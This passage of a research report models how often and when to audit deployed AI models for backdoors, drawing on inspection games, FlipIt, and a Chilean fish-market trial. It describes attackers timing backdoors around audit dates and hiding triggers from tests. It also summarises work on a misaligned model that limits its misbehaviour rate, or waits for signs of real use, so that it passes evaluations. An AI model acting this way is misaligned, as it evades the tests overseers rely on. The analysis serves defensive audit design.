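An auditor can adjust a scanner in the same way, but the right setting depends on whether misses are due to chance or persistent. Suppose a stricter threshold lowers the false positive rate from 6% to 1% and the sensitivity from 80% to 60%. An audit then costs $10,000 instead of $20,000. With chance misses, the stricter threshold reduces the total yearly cost from about $110,000 to $97,000, because more frequent audits make up for the lower sensitivity. With persistent misses and a model used for three years, the yearly cost rises from $140,000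 to $169,000, because the additional backdoors the scanner misses are never found.

### A cheap test often or an expensive one rarely

Bautista-Gomez and colleagues also work out which of several detectors to use against silent errors, which corrupt a calculation without stopping it. Some detectors run quickly but catch only part of the errors. One that they cite catches about half, with almost no false alarms. They find that the most useful detector is the one with the highest ratio of accuracy to running time, where accuracy is r/(2 − r) for a detector that catches a share r of errors.

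This agrees with the chance-miss formula above. At the best interval, the yearly cost is 2√(cλh(1/s − 1/2)), so the best test has the lowest c(1/s − 1/2). Since 1/s − 1/2 equals (2 − s)/(2s), that test also has the highest ratio of accuracy to cost. In their model, too, each detector gets a fresh chance to catch an error that earlier ones missed. But their model also includes a perfect check before every save, and operators of AI models have no equivalent.

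The following table compares a $2,000 test that catches 50% of backdoors with a $20,000 test that catches 95%, again with λh at $200,000 and a three-year service life.

| Test | Chance misses: best interval | Chance misses: yearly cost | Persistent misses: best interval | Persistent misses: yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000, 50% sensitivity | 1.0 month | $49,000 | 2.4 months | $170,000 |
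| $20,000, 95% sensitivity | 5.1 months | $94,000 | 5.5 months | $102,000 |

If the misses are due to chance, the cheap test costs about half as much overall as the expensive one, because monthly repeats soon find what a single run misses. The expensive test is much better if a test that misses a backdoor once will keep missing it.

An operator can also combine the cheap and expensive tests. If the misses are persistent and the expensive test catches everything the cheap one does, running the cheap test every 2.4 months and the expensive one every eight months would cost about $95,000 a year, slightly less than using the expensive test alone.

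Safety engineers often combine partial and full tests in this way. In an example from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, a system gets regular partial tests and a full test after four years. The partial tests keep the risk low in the parts they cover, but the risk in the untested part keeps rising and makes up most of the total by the end of the four years. Risk could build up unnoticed in the same way while a cheap scanner keeps returning clean results.

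### Auditing when the estimated risk reaches a limit

An operator can keep an estimate of the risk and audit when it reaches a limit, instead of fixing dates in advance. If λ is constant and nothing else is known, this leads to regular audits. In the example with a perfect test, the risk rises from zero after each clean audit to 0.89% after 5.4 months, when the next audit is due. A limit is more useful when the risk doesn't rise steadily. For example, news of an attack on a supplier could immediately push the estimate past the limit.

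*A Quickest Detection Problem with False Negatives* (De Angelis, Garg and Zhou, 2022) calculates the best limit for a test that misses by chance. In its main example, a patient watches for symptoms at home with a thermometer or similar device, at almost no cost, and pays for a proper test when illness seems likely enough. Tests for early cancer can miss the disease, and the paper cites a false negative rate of up to 10% for laboratory COVID-19 tests.

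In their model, a noisy signal starts to drift at an unknown moment, and an observer tries to detect the change. The observer continuously updates the probability that the change has happened and pays for an inspection when that probability reaches a limit. An inspection can miss a change, so a clean result only lowers the probability, through the same Bayesian update as in the first example above. In one of their simulations, with a 40% miss rate, the observer inspects whenever the probability reaches 79%, and each clean result lowers it to 60%. If the probability is still above the limit after a clean result, the observer inspects again immediately.

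De Angelis and colleagues prove that the limit should be higher for a less accurate test. In their numerical results, an observer with a less accurate test waits longer before the first inspection but then inspects again sooner. The same happens with backdoors if the model is clean at deployment. With a perfect test, audits come every 5.4 months. With 50% sensitivity and chance misses, the limit rises from 0.89% to 1.03%, the first audit comes after 6.2 months, and later ones follow every 3.1 months. If the signal carries no information and the risk is small, their condition for the best limit gives the same interval as the chance-miss formula.

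Their free signal resembles runtime monitoring, where a suspicious pattern of outputs could justify an earlier audit. However, a backdoor that hasn't fired yet may give no signal. Their model leaves out false positives and assumes that errors are independent across inspections, so it doesn't cover persistent misses.

Engineers use similar limits for bridges, offshore platforms and other structures. *Optimal Adaptive Inspection and Maintenance Planning for Deteriorating Structural Systems* (Bismut and Straub, 2021) gives the example of inspecting a structure whenever its estimated reliability falls below a threshold. It also shows that recalculating the plan for the rest of the service life as inspection results come in lowers the expected total cost. An operator could likewise recalculate its audit plan after each audit, model update or change in the threat.

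*A dependent complex degrading system with non-periodic inspection times* (Castro and Landesa, 2024) bases the date of the next inspection on how many defects the last one found and how large they were. This works for corrosion, which an inspector can see growing long before anything breaks. A backdoor doesn't usually pass through visible early stages, so a clean audit helps little in choosing the next date. Castro and Landesa also assume that inspections are perfect.

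*When Should the FDA Inspect Pharmaceutical Manufacturing Facilities* (Kosmas and Ergun, 2023) gives a simpler rule for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The law once required the FDA to inspect drug factories at least every two years, which it struggled to do. A 2012 law removed the fixed interval, and the FDA now chooses factories by a risk score.

In the model, a factory has one of three quality ratings, which the FDA can't see between inspections. The quality can decline over time, and a factory with a worse rating may be more likely to break down or close for maintenance without warning. The FDA gains one point for every period the factory operates, loses d points if the factory breaks down, and loses fewer than d points if it closes for maintenance. An inspection reveals the true rating and ends the calculation.

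Kosmas and Ergun prove that the FDA only has to compare inspecting now with waiting one more period, provided the chance of a disruption never decreases between inspections. If inspecting now is better than waiting one period, it is also better than waiting longer. If we consider only breakdowns, the FDA should inspect once the chance of a breakdown in the next period reaches 1/(d + 1), where d is the penalty. With a penalty of 49 points, that threshold is 2%.

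An operator could use the same comparison each month instead of planning years ahead. But Kosmas and Ergun assume that inspections are accurate and leave out their cost, which the FDA has already budgeted for. Accuracy and cost matter most when choosing a schedule for backdoor audits.

### When nobody knows how often backdoors arrive

The least certain figure in these calculations is λ, because there is no reliable count of backdoors in deployed models from which to estimate it. The next table shows how the best schedule changes with λ when the other figures stay the same, for a perfect test and a model in use for three years.

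| Chance of a new backdoor per year | Best interval | Audits after deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 4.5 years | None |
| 0.2% | 17 months | 1 |
| 2% | 5.4 months | 6 |
| 20% | 1.7 months | 20 |

The square root reduces the effect of an error in estimating λ. If the true λ is four times the operator's estimate, the operator's interval is twice as long as the best one. An interval x times the best one multiplies the yearly cost of audits and detectable losses by (x + 1/x)/2, so this operator's cost is 25% above the minimum. If the estimate of λ is wrong by a factor of 100, the interval is wrong by a factor of ten and the cost is about five times the minimum.

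An operator who can only give a range for λ can choose the interval with the smallest worst-case error. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* derives a schedule of this kind for a system whose probability of failure is unknown. With the formula above, that interval comes from using the geometric mean of the highest and lowest plausible values. If λ is between 0.2% and 20% a year, the operator should use 2% and audit every 5.4 months. The yearly cost will then be at most 74% higher than with the ideal interval. The same method works for h, which may be just as hard to estimate, because λ and h appear in the formulas only as the product λh.

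Audit results improve the estimate of λ very slowly. If an operator audits one model for three years with a perfect test and finds nothing, λ could still be as high as one backdoor a year at 95% confidence. Finding nothing in a thousand models over a year would lower that limit to 0.3% a year. If the test can detect only half of all backdoors, the limit is 0.6%, and the operator can't learn from the audits that the test misses the other half.

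## When the adversary responds to the audit schedule

The interval formulas in the previous section assume that backdoors arrive at times unrelated to the audits. But a supplier who sends updates, or an intruder who can edit the stored weights, may know the audit dates and plan around them. An attacker who poisoned the model before deployment can no longer choose the timing, but could have designed the backdoor to get past the tests they expected.

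### Fixed dates and random dates

Suppose an operator audits a model every 1 January and 1 July with a perfect test. A backdoor inserted at a random time will be present for three months on average before an audit finds it. An attacker who knows the dates can insert one on 2 January and have almost six months. If the attacker also restores the original weights on 30 June, no audit will find the backdoor. People and firms do adjust their behavior to inspection dates. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi found in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* that US nursing homes make less effort after an inspection and more as the next one approaches.

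Now suppose the operator audits at random times, at an average rate of μ audits a year, so that an audit is equally likely on any day, however recent the last one was. If each audit catches the backdoor with probability s, independently of earlier results, successful audits come at a rate of μs and the backdoor lasts for an average of:

1/(μs)

With randomly timed audits averaging two a year and a sensitivity of 80%, the mean time to detection is 7.5 months, whenever the attacker acts. An attacker who removes the backdoor after D years escapes detection with probability e^(−μsD), where μ is the average number of audits a year and s is the sensitivity. Using the backdoor for five months therefore carries a 49% risk of detection, compared with no risk under the fixed dates.

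Random audits cost more than evenly spaced ones if the attacker does not react to the schedule. Some of the gaps between random audits are long, and a backdoor is more likely to arrive in a long gap than a short one. With a perfect test, the mean exposure equals the average interval between audits, twice as long as with audits evenly spaced at that interval. In the previous section's main example, evenly spaced audits with a perfect test cost $89,000 a year in total. The best random schedule averages one audit every 3.8 months and costs $126,000 a year. The extra $37,000 has no benefit if no attacker can react to the schedule.

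Operators can often avoid the need for random audit timing. If the weights can change only through approved updates, auditing every update leaves an attacker no gap between audits to exploit, and a daily file-integrity check covers changes made outside the update process. Random timing matters more when an attacker could get around these controls, or when the operator uses a model through an online interface and can't tell when the supplier changes it.

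The 1/(μs) formula also assumes chance misses. Random timing does nothing to correct persistent ones.

### The inspection game

Mathematicians have studied this problem since the 1960s, when the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to monitor each other's compliance with arms control agreements. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) describes the simplest version. One party decides whether to violate a rule and an inspector decides whether to inspect, each without knowing the other's choice. In each cell of the table, the first number is the inspected party's payoff and the second is the inspector's.

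| | Inspect | Don't inspect |
|---|---|---|
| **Violate** | −1, 1 | 2, −2 |
| **Comply** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the inspector always inspects, the other party will comply, and the inspector will then want to save the cost of inspecting. But if the inspector stops inspecting, the other party will violate. No pair of fixed choices is stable, so in equilibrium both sides choose at random. With these payoffs, the inspector inspects two-thirds of the time and the other party violates a quarter of the time.

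In the general version, an inspection catches a violation with probability s. The violator gains g if they escape and pays a fine f if an inspection catches them. The inspector pays c per inspection, loses g when a violation succeeds and collects f when an inspection catches one. The equilibrium rates are:

chance of violation = c / (s(g + f))

chance of inspection = g / (s(g + f))

Suppose a supplier could gain g = $1 million from a backdoor and would lose f = $3 million if an audit found it, and that an audit costs $20,000 and has 80% sensitivity. The operator should audit each update with 31% probability, and the supplier will plant a backdoor in 0.6% of updates. If the sensitivity falls to 40%, both rates double. A less sensitive test therefore calls for more audits, but if the sensitivity falls below g/(g + f), which is 25% here, even auditing every update wouldn't deter the supplier.

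This result assumes that the supplier can't tell in advance whether the scanner will miss a particular backdoor. If the scanner misses the same backdoors every time and the supplier can run it before each release, audits that use it won't deter the supplier.

Deterrence also depends on the fine. A supplier could lose a contract and an employee could lose a career, but an anonymous person who posts poisoned data online may lose only the cost of the attempt, which was under $100 in Paxton-Fear's demonstration. When f is close to zero, g/(g + f) is close to one, so only a near-perfect test on every update would deter the attacker. Audits can still limit the damage by finding backdoors.

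Each side's equilibrium rate depends on the other's payoffs. For example, Kolokoltsov and colleagues cite a version by Tsebelis in which a heavier penalty reduces how often the authorities need to enforce the law but doesn't reduce the crime rate.

In an early version of the game, studied by Dresher and Kuhn, the inspector has a fixed number of inspections to spread over a larger number of periods, and the other party can count them. A supplier whose contract allows two surprise audits a year would be free to act as soon as the second was over. Auditing at a constant random rate avoids this, but makes the number of audits vary. At an average of two a year, 14% of years would have no audit and another 14% would have four or more.

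Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir studied how an inspector should choose a test when the violator can choose how to cheat. The inspector sets an acceptable false alarm rate, then picks the test that misses least often against the violation it is worst at detecting. Against a well-informed attacker, backdoor scanners should therefore be compared by their detection rate on the type of backdoor they detect worst, rather than by their average across a set of planted backdoors. A scanner that catches 90% of backdoors triggered by fixed strings but none triggered by topics is worse in this comparison than one that catches 40% of both.

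### When predictable inspections work better

In *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, Ball and Knoepfle consider an employer who hires someone for a long project that will end in either a breakthrough or a breakdown. Work makes a breakthrough more likely and a breakdown less likely, but the employer can't see whether the employee is working without paying for an inspection. If an inspection catches the employee shirking, the employer fires them. Predictable inspections are best if work mainly brings about breakthroughs, and random ones if it mainly prevents breakdowns. Guarding training data and controlling access to weights mainly prevent breakdowns, so the result favours surprise audits of suppliers.

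The best schedule also depends on the purpose of the audit. If the operator only wants information about a model, and nobody is adjusting that model to the schedule, audits should be evenly spaced to keep the average exposure as short as possible. Random dates are better for keeping a supplier honest, because the supplier then never has a safe period.

Regular audit dates can also encourage honesty if the supplier can report its own problems. *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) models an inspected party that can fall out of compliance at random times, can make this less likely through effort, and can voluntarily disclose a lapse. Periodic inspections on fixed dates achieve the most compliance in that model. The model could describe a supplier that discovers an intrusion in its own training system, but not one that planted the backdoor.

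How often to inspect also depends on the supplier's pay. In Fallah and Jordan's *Contract Design With Safety Inspections* (2023), a company can save money by skipping safety measures, but loses its whole payment if an inspection reveals this or if harmful side effects appear. Suppose the payment is $1 million, the safety measures cost $50,000 and side effects would appear 1% of the time. The company will take the measures if the chance of an inspection is at least 4%. Fallah and Jordan assume accurate inspections, and if an inspection would reveal only half of lapses, the required chance rises to 8%.

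If safety measures become more expensive, the best inspection rate may go up or down, because the customer also has to pay the company more, which gives the company more to lose. Fallah and Jordan also give an example in which a customer with a limited inspection budget stops inspecting the companies that are most expensive to inspect, which gives companies a reason to make inspection difficult. An AI supplier could do so by refusing to share a model's weights, which would rule out most of the scanners described earlier.

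### FlipIt, a game of stealthy takeover

Van Dijk and colleagues devised FlipIt to model long-running cyberattacks in which an intruder secretly takes over a system. *QFlip* (Oakley and Oprea, 2019) describes the game as a contest between a defender and an attacker for a single resource, such as a password, a cryptographic key or a computer. Either player can move at any time, and whoever moved last is in control. Neither can see who is in control without moving. A player's score is their time in control minus a penalty for each move.

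A common strategy is to move at fixed intervals from a random starting point. Jiao, Chen and Hong (2025), in *BG-FlipIn*, give the defender's share of time in control when both players do this. If the defender moves D times a year and the attacker A times, the share is:

- D/(2A) if the defender moves no more often than the attacker
- 1 − A/(2D) if the defender moves more often

When the defender moves less often than the attacker, the chance that the defender moves between two successive attacker moves is D/A. On average, that move comes halfway through the interval, so the defender controls the remaining half. A defender who moves quarterly against an attacker who moves monthly is in control 17% of the time. If they swap rates, that rises to 83%.

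The attacker may be able to find out when the defender last moved, perhaps from system logs. If the defender moves at fixed intervals, the attacker's best response is then to move immediately after each of the defender's moves. An attacker who did this only four times a year would take almost all control from a quarterly defender. Random moves at a constant rate prevent this, because the time of the last move doesn't help predict the next. We calculate that a defender who makes four random moves a year on average has control 15% of the time against a monthly attacker. This is slightly less than the 17% from fixed intervals, but the attacker can't reduce it by reading the logs.

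How often each player should move depends on what the moves cost. Jiao and colleagues derive an equilibrium for when the attacker's moves cost less than the defender's. If no insider is interfering, the fraction of time the defender is in control is half the ratio of the attacker's cost to the defender's. When the attacker's moves cost a tenth as much, the defender is in control only 5% of the time. Making attacks more expensive, for instance by restricting who can write to the weight file, can therefore help the defender more than moving often.

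FlipIt assumes that a defender's move always restores control. Reloading verified weights fits this assumption for any edit made since the last reload, because it overwrites the edit. It also takes far fewer resources than an audit and requires no test, but it can't remove a backdoor in the original weights, because the verified copy contains it too. An audit that can miss a backdoor doesn't always restore control. If misses are due to chance and the timing is random, a test with sensitivity s is like a move that works only a share s of the time, so the defender needs 1/s times as many audits as with a perfect test. If the test can never detect the backdoor, no number of audits will restore control.

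### A model that limits its own misbehaviour

An attacker who can't influence the audit dates can still decide how often the backdoor acts. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) analyses a company that runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests and deploys it only if it writes no insecure code in any of them. After deployment, users give it 10,000 tasks. The company initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the model is misaligned, which here means inclined to write insecure code once deployed. Poisoned training data is one possible cause. The analysis assumes only that the model behaves as if it were pursuing a goal, not that it has desires.

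Suppose first that a misaligned model writes insecure code on a random 1% of tasks. It would have only a 0.004% chance of passing all 1,000 tests, so if a model passed, the company could be almost certain it was safe.

Now suppose that the model's rate of misbehaviour, p, is the one that produces the most insecure code overall. The model can't tell tests from real tasks, so it has the same rate in both. With N tests, the best rate maximises the chance of passing multiplied by the amount of harm afterwards:

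(1 − p)^N × p

The maximum is at p = 1/(N + 1), or 1 in 1,001. The model then has about a 37% chance of passing all the tests, and if it passes, it writes insecure code about 10 times in 10,000 tasks. By Bayes' rule, a model that passes has a 27% chance of being misaligned. The same 1,000 clean results that were almost conclusive for a fixed rate of 1% are now fairly weak evidence. But testing still catches 63% of misaligned models and forces the rest to behave well almost all of the time.

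These figures assume that the model gains nothing from writing secure code after deployment. If a secure answer were worth even a thousandth as much to it as an insecure one, the formula would give a best rate of zero, because deployment itself would be worth protecting. If the model did slightly better by not being deployed than by writing secure code, it would take more risks and pass less often. Assuming no such gain is reasonable for a planted backdoor, because the attacker benefits only from the harm.

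Kovařík and colleagues then consider a model that sometimes sees a clue that it is in real use. If such clues are common enough, its best strategy is to behave well unless it sees one. It will then pass every test, and adding more tests won't improve the company's chances of catching it. If tests never contain clues and secure code is worth nothing to the model, we calculate that waiting for a clue is best when at least 1 in N + 1 real tasks contains one, where N is the number of tests. With 1,000 tests, that is 1 in 1,001. Extra tests make waiting more attractive because they increase the risk of misbehaving without a clue.

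If tests often contain clues that they are tests and real tasks contain none, a task without a clue is probably real, so the model misbehaves on it. Some tests will also lack clues, and running more of these tests can improve the chance of catching the model.

### When the auditor doesn't always notice the harm

The game with 1,000 tests assumes that the company notices every piece of insecure code. The following extension is our own derivation, not a result from Kovařík and colleagues. Suppose that the company notices each harmful act during testing with probability d, independently of the others. The model's best rate now maximises (1 − dp)^N × p, which gives:

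p = 1/(d(N + 1))

This holds as long as the result is no greater than one. If d is 50%, the model can misbehave twice as often as before and still have a 37% chance of passing. The company can offset this by doubling the number of tests, which brings the rate of misbehavior back to about 1 in 1,000. In this game, the company again needs to test more when the test is less sensitive.

| Case | Chance of passing | Harmful acts in 10,000 tasks if deployed |
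|---|---|---|
| Fixed rate of 1%, 1,000 tests | 0.004% | 100 |
| Best rate, all harm noticed, 1,000 tests | 37% | 10 |
| Best rate, half of harm noticed, 1,000 tests | 37% | 20 |
| Best rate, half of harm noticed, 2,000 tests | 37% | 10 |
| Trigger in 1% of real tasks and in no tests | 100% | 100 |

Doubling the tests works only if the company's failures to notice are due to chance. Kovařík and colleagues also consider a harmful act that the evaluator can never distinguish from good behaviour. An example might be a security flaw that the company's code checker doesn't recognise. If such an act is available, a misaligned model has no reason to behave well, because it can always choose that act over an honest answer.

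### A secret trigger that never appears in tests

A trigger is the kind of clue that makes extra tests useless. A model with the last backdoor in the table passes every test, however many the company runs, and then causes 100 harmful acts. The 37% chance of passing, the limit of about 10 harmful acts, and the rule about doubling the tests don't apply.

Some of these results hold again if the auditor draws test prompts at random from real use. Suppose the trigger is an ordinary word or topic that appears in 1 in 1,000 requests. An auditor who replays N = 1,000 logged requests has a 63% chance of including at least one that contains it. If the auditor recognises the resulting harm half the time (d = 0.5), the chance of detection is 39%. The attacker now faces the same tradeoff as the misaligned model, because a more common trigger does more harm but is more likely to appear in the sample. The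 attacker's best trigger frequency is again 1/(d(N + 1)), and doubling the sample makes up for halving d.

This doesn't work if the attacker keeps the trigger secret until the attack, or if the trigger is a future date. No logged request will contain it before then, so the auditor could replay the whole log and find nothing. The auditor would need a method that doesn't depend on coming across the trigger by chance, such as extracting it from training text the model has memorised or testing future dates. Kovařík and colleagues think that an advanced model might also evade tests that examine its internal workings, though this may be harder than passing an ordinary benchmark.

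Kovařík and colleagues describe their models as basic illustrations and warn against taking the numbers as facts about real systems. In particular, they say it would be a mistake to conclude that enough tests can make the harm as small as the company likes. A secret trigger is one reason that conclusion would be wrong.

### Checks disguised as ordinary use

A similar calculation appears in Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru's *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (2026). They study a service that keeps a register of AI agents and decides which may contact each other. An attacker who takes over part of the service could let blocked agents through or ignore an instruction to shut one down. To detect this, ordinary users audit the service by sending it requests with known correct answers. For example, a user registers two agents that aren't allowed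 to communicate, then checks whether the service lets them.

The auditor makes m checks in each cycle, with a time t between cycles. The service misbehaves on each request with probability a, and a check that meets misbehaviour detects it with probability s. If the checks are independent, the mean time to detection is:

t / (1 − (1 − as)^m)

Laws and colleagues use four checks per cycle and assume that s is one. A service that misbehaves on 10% of requests then lasts an average of 2.9 cycles, and one that misbehaves on 1% lasts about 25. Halving s roughly doubles the second figure, to 50 cycles. An attacker who wants at least a 90% chance of getting through four cycles undetected can misbehave on no more than 0.66% of requests. Frequent checks therefore limit the harm from an undetected attacker, as in the game with 1,000 tests.

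This only works if the service can't tell auditors from other users. Laws and colleagues recommend that auditors use the same software as everyone else, behave realistically and vary the timing and content of their checks. An operator who tests a model through an online interface could do the same, since a supplier might otherwise route recognisable test requests to a copy without the backdoor.

Their formula is about a service, not a model's weights, and a backdoor doesn't misbehave at a random rate. If the checks never include the secret trigger, a is zero and the mean time to detection is infinite. It is also infinite if the trigger sometimes appears in the checks but the auditor never recognises the harm, because s is then zero.

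### Interpreting a run of clean audits

A supplier may have a clean record because it is honest or because audits have deterred it so far. Lukyanov (2026), in *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap*, models a firm that either always complies or breaks the rules when it pays to do so. Call the second kind opportunistic. Suppose that it commits a violation in a given period with probability v and that an audit detects a violation with probability d. Each clean audit then multiplies the odds that the firm is the honest kind by:

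1/(1 − dv)

Suppose an audit detects 90% of violations and a firm is equally likely to be honest or opportunistic. If an opportunistic firm would always violate, one clean audit raises the probability that the firm is honest from 50% to 91%, and ten make it almost certain. If fear of audits keeps an opportunistic firm's violation rate down to 10%, one clean audit raises the probability to only 52%, and ten raise it to 72%. An operator who audits a firm less often because of its clean record may therefore remove the deterrent that produced the record.

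These figures assume that each audit has an independent chance of detecting a violation. They don't apply when an unchanged model is audited repeatedly with a test that misses the same violation each time. The operator should therefore count the different models and methods the record covers, as well as the audits.

A firm can learn something about the inspector from a period without an audit, even though that period gives no information about the firm. In Lukyanov's model, some inspectors lack the capacity to carry out many audits, and the firm doesn't know whether it faces one of them. In his numerical example, a constrained inspector audits in 2% of periods and a fully functioning one in up to 80%. A firm that thinks the two are equally likely, and expects full effort from a functioning inspector, initially puts the chance of an audit at 41%. This falls to 15% after one period without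 an audit and to 2.7% after three. The firm may then start to violate the rules even if the inspector is trying as hard as possible, which Lukyanov calls a capacity trap.

In that example, the firm benefits from violating in the short term if the expected chance of an audit is below 22%, but it might still comply to protect its future business, because in this model a detected violation ends the relationship. If both parties value the next period half as much as the present one, 61 missed audits in a row are enough to guarantee the trap. If they value it 99% as much, the proof requires 9,892. Lukyanov points out that these are upper limits from the proof, not predictions of when firms will start to violate.

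A drawback of random timing is that a supplier audited twice a year on average will sometimes go a whole year without an audit and may conclude that the operator has stopped checking. Lukyanov shows that the expected rate of auditing falls less during such gaps if the weakest inspectors audit more often, even if the strongest audit less and the average starts out the same. An operator could apply this by setting a maximum gap between surprise audits and keeping enough staff to meet it.

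### Dividing audits among several models

An operator with several models and a limited budget also has to decide which ones to audit. In a Stackelberg security game, a defender commits to a plan for protecting a set of targets, and an attacker studies the plan before choosing one to attack. If the plan is random, the attacker knows the probabilities but not which targets the defender will protect on a given day. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) proposes using these games for AI oversight. The US Federal Air Marshals Service, the US Coast Guard and Los Angeles International Airport have used such games to plan patrols.

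Suppose an operator can audit one of two models each month. An undetected backdoor would be worth $3 million to an attacker in model A and $1 million in model B, and a detected one would be worth nothing. With a perfect test, the operator should audit A 75% of the time, which gives the attacker the same expected gain, $750,000, from either model. With a sensitivity of 80%, the operator should audit A 88% of the time. If the sensitivity is below 67%, the operator should audit A every month, because attacking A is then more profitable than attacking B even if A is always audited and B never is. A less sensitive test therefore concentrates the audits on the more valuable target.

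The best way to divide inspection time also depends on how much each additional hour adds to the chance of detection. Kolokoltsov and colleagues cite work by Avenhaus and Kilgour on an inspector with two parties to watch. If each hour adds less than the one before, the inspector should split the time between the parties. If each hour adds more, the inspector should pick one party at random and spend all the time there. A scanner that finds nothing until it has generated thousands of outputs would fall into the second category.

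Kim and colleagues suggest three uses: choosing which training data to check for poisoning, assigning reviewers to areas such as medicine and coding, and deciding which model to trust with which task. They argue that checks must be random because attackers can exploit any regular pattern, even after seeing only part of it. They assume that the attacker knows the full plan. They accept that this would rarely be true, but consider the assumption cautious, since a plan that works against a well-informed attacker should also work against one who knows less.

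The main difficulty is that these games require a value for every target, both with and without protection. An airport can list its terminals and estimate the damage from an attack on each. A language model has an open-ended range of tasks, and its failures may be subtle or delayed. Kim and colleagues say that operators would have to learn these values while the models were in use, and that the values could shift quickly. They report no experiments on AI systems, so the evidence that these games improve security comes entirely from physical patrols.

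## What field experiments on inspection schedules show

Nobody appears to have published a field trial comparing schedules for backdoor audits of AI models, so evidence on how people respond to inspection schedules has to come from other industries. The most informative study took place in Chilean fish markets, where researchers assigned inspection schedules at random and could detect illegal sales that the inspectors missed.

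### A randomised trial in Chilean fish markets

Chile bans the fishing and sale of Pacific hake every September, when the fish reproduces. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak ran a trial with the national fisheries agency, Sernapesca, during the 2015 ban (*Slippery Fish*, 2022).

The vendors work in groups, called circuits, that move between outdoor markets on set days of the week. The researchers randomly assigned 83 of 106 circuits to inspections and the other 23 to none. On each visit, two officials searched every fish stall. A vendor caught selling hake lost the fish and paid a fine of $200, about two weeks' earnings.

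The researchers also randomised the schedule. Inspectors were supposed to visit 39 circuits at the same times every week and the other 44 on days that changed from week to week. Separately, 49 circuits were due one visit a week and 34 were due two. The inspectors didn't know they were part of a study.

To measure illegal sales, 29 mystery shoppers made about 900 visits to stalls in September. They asked for hake even when they couldn't see any, to detect sales that vendors were hiding from inspectors. They recorded whether a stall would sell them hake, but not how much it had, because asking would have raised suspicion.

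In the circuits assigned no inspections, the share of stalls selling hake in any form fell by 36 percentage points after the first week of the ban. The table shows how much further it fell in the inspected circuits. The figures for openly displayed hake come from *Enforcing Regulation under Illicit Adaptation* (Gonzalez Lira and Mobarak, 2018), an earlier version of the study.

| Schedule | Circuits | Average visits made | Extra fall in fresh hake on open display | Extra fall in all hake sales |
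|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 39 | 2.4 | 9 points | 6 points |
| Unpredictable | 44 | 2.7 | 24 points | 19 points |
| Frequent | 34 | 4.1 | 6 points | 7 points |
| Infrequent | 49 | 1.4 | 20 points | 16 points |

Unpredictable visits reduced total sales by 13 points more than predictable ones (p = 0.036). That p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 26 points, so it is fairly clear that unpredictable visits worked better, but not by how much. The effect of predictable visits was too small to distinguish from zero. Unpredictable schedules cost the agency about 10% more to run because it had to keep staff on call. Even so, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak estimate that each hake saved cost $4.51 with unpredictable visits and $13.11 with predictable ones.

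The result for frequency is much weaker. Infrequent visits seemed to work better by 9 points, but the p-value was 0.28, and the true difference could be anywhere from about 26 points in favour of infrequent visits to 7 points in favour of frequent ones. When the researchers counted stalls that closed during the ban as not selling hake, the gap between frequent and infrequent visits shrank to under 6 points, while the gap between predictable and unpredictable visits stayed at about 14. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak conclude that frequent monitoring backfired. Their data are compatible with that, but also with frequent visits being somewhat better.

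Inspectors also missed many of the planned visits. Only 69% of the circuits assigned to inspections received any, and 22% of the circuits assigned to no inspections received at least one. This probably made the measured effects smaller than they would have been if the inspectors had followed the plan.

### What the vendors learned

Vendors found two ways to keep selling hake. Some hid it, often in a cooler behind their price board. Others put fresh hake on ice and claimed to have frozen it in August, before the ban. The ban covered frozen hake too, but inspectors were much less likely to fine a vendor who made this claim.

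After inspections began, 3.2% of vendors in the inspected circuits sold hidden hake and 7.2% sold "frozen" hake. The mystery shoppers found neither in uninspected circuits more than 10 kilometres from an inspected one. In the inspected circuits, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake in the last week of September were hiding or freezing it, including almost all of those that had received four visits.

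In the 2018 version, Gonzalez Lira and Mobarak report that hiding hake was about 3.5 times as common under frequent, predictable visits as under any other combination (p = 0.01). Vendors on that schedule had the most chances to learn when inspectors came and where they looked. However, only 19 circuits had that schedule, and the 3.2% rate across all inspected circuits implies that shoppers saw hidden hake about 20 times at most. The 2022 version omits the comparison, so the result is better treated as tentative.

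Vendors also moved their illegal sales to other days. In the second half of the month, the same vendors were more likely to sell hake on weekdays when inspectors had not visited than on weekdays when they had. This comparison isn't experimental, because Sernapesca chose which of a circuit's markets to visit, partly for convenience.

The inspectors' own records would have been misleading. Inspectors reported illegal hake at 11% of the stalls they visited, about a third of the share that the mystery shoppers found. Part of the gap may come from differences in when and where the two groups went, or from inspectors not reporting everything they saw.

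Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak explain these results with a model in which each visit has two opposite effects. It makes the vendor expect more visits, which discourages selling, but it also teaches the vendor how to avoid a fine. Suppose a vendor gains v from selling hake, pays a fine f if caught, spends c on hiding the fish and has a probability e of escaping the fine when inspected. Selling hidden hake stops being worthwhile when the chance of a visit is above:

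(v − c) / (f(1 − e))

In their simulations, the average gain is 1, the fine is 18, hiding costs 0.1 and an experienced vendor escapes 70% of fines. Deterring an experienced vendor then requires a 17% chance of a visit, but deterring one who can only sell openly requires only 6%. The vendor's skill at hiding has the same effect as a less sensitive test in the inspection game described earlier.

In this model, the best frequency of visits changes over time. Frequent visits work better at first, then worse for a while because vendors learn faster from them, and better again once there is little left to learn. A one-month trial can't show which frequency would be best over several years. Unpredictable visits are generally better, but in the model, an agency with too few inspectors to deter sales in every market does better in the long run by concentrating on one market and accepting sales in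 the others.

Vendors may have kept adapting after September. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak cite a scheme to monitor nurses' attendance in India that worked at first but had no effect after 18 months, because health officials had found ways to undermine it.

### Restaurant inspections in Chicago

In 2015, data scientists working with the city of Chicago built a model to predict which routine food inspections would find a critical violation, the most serious kind. They then reordered two months of past inspections so that the restaurants with the highest predicted risk came first. In that order, inspectors would have found critical violations seven days sooner on average.

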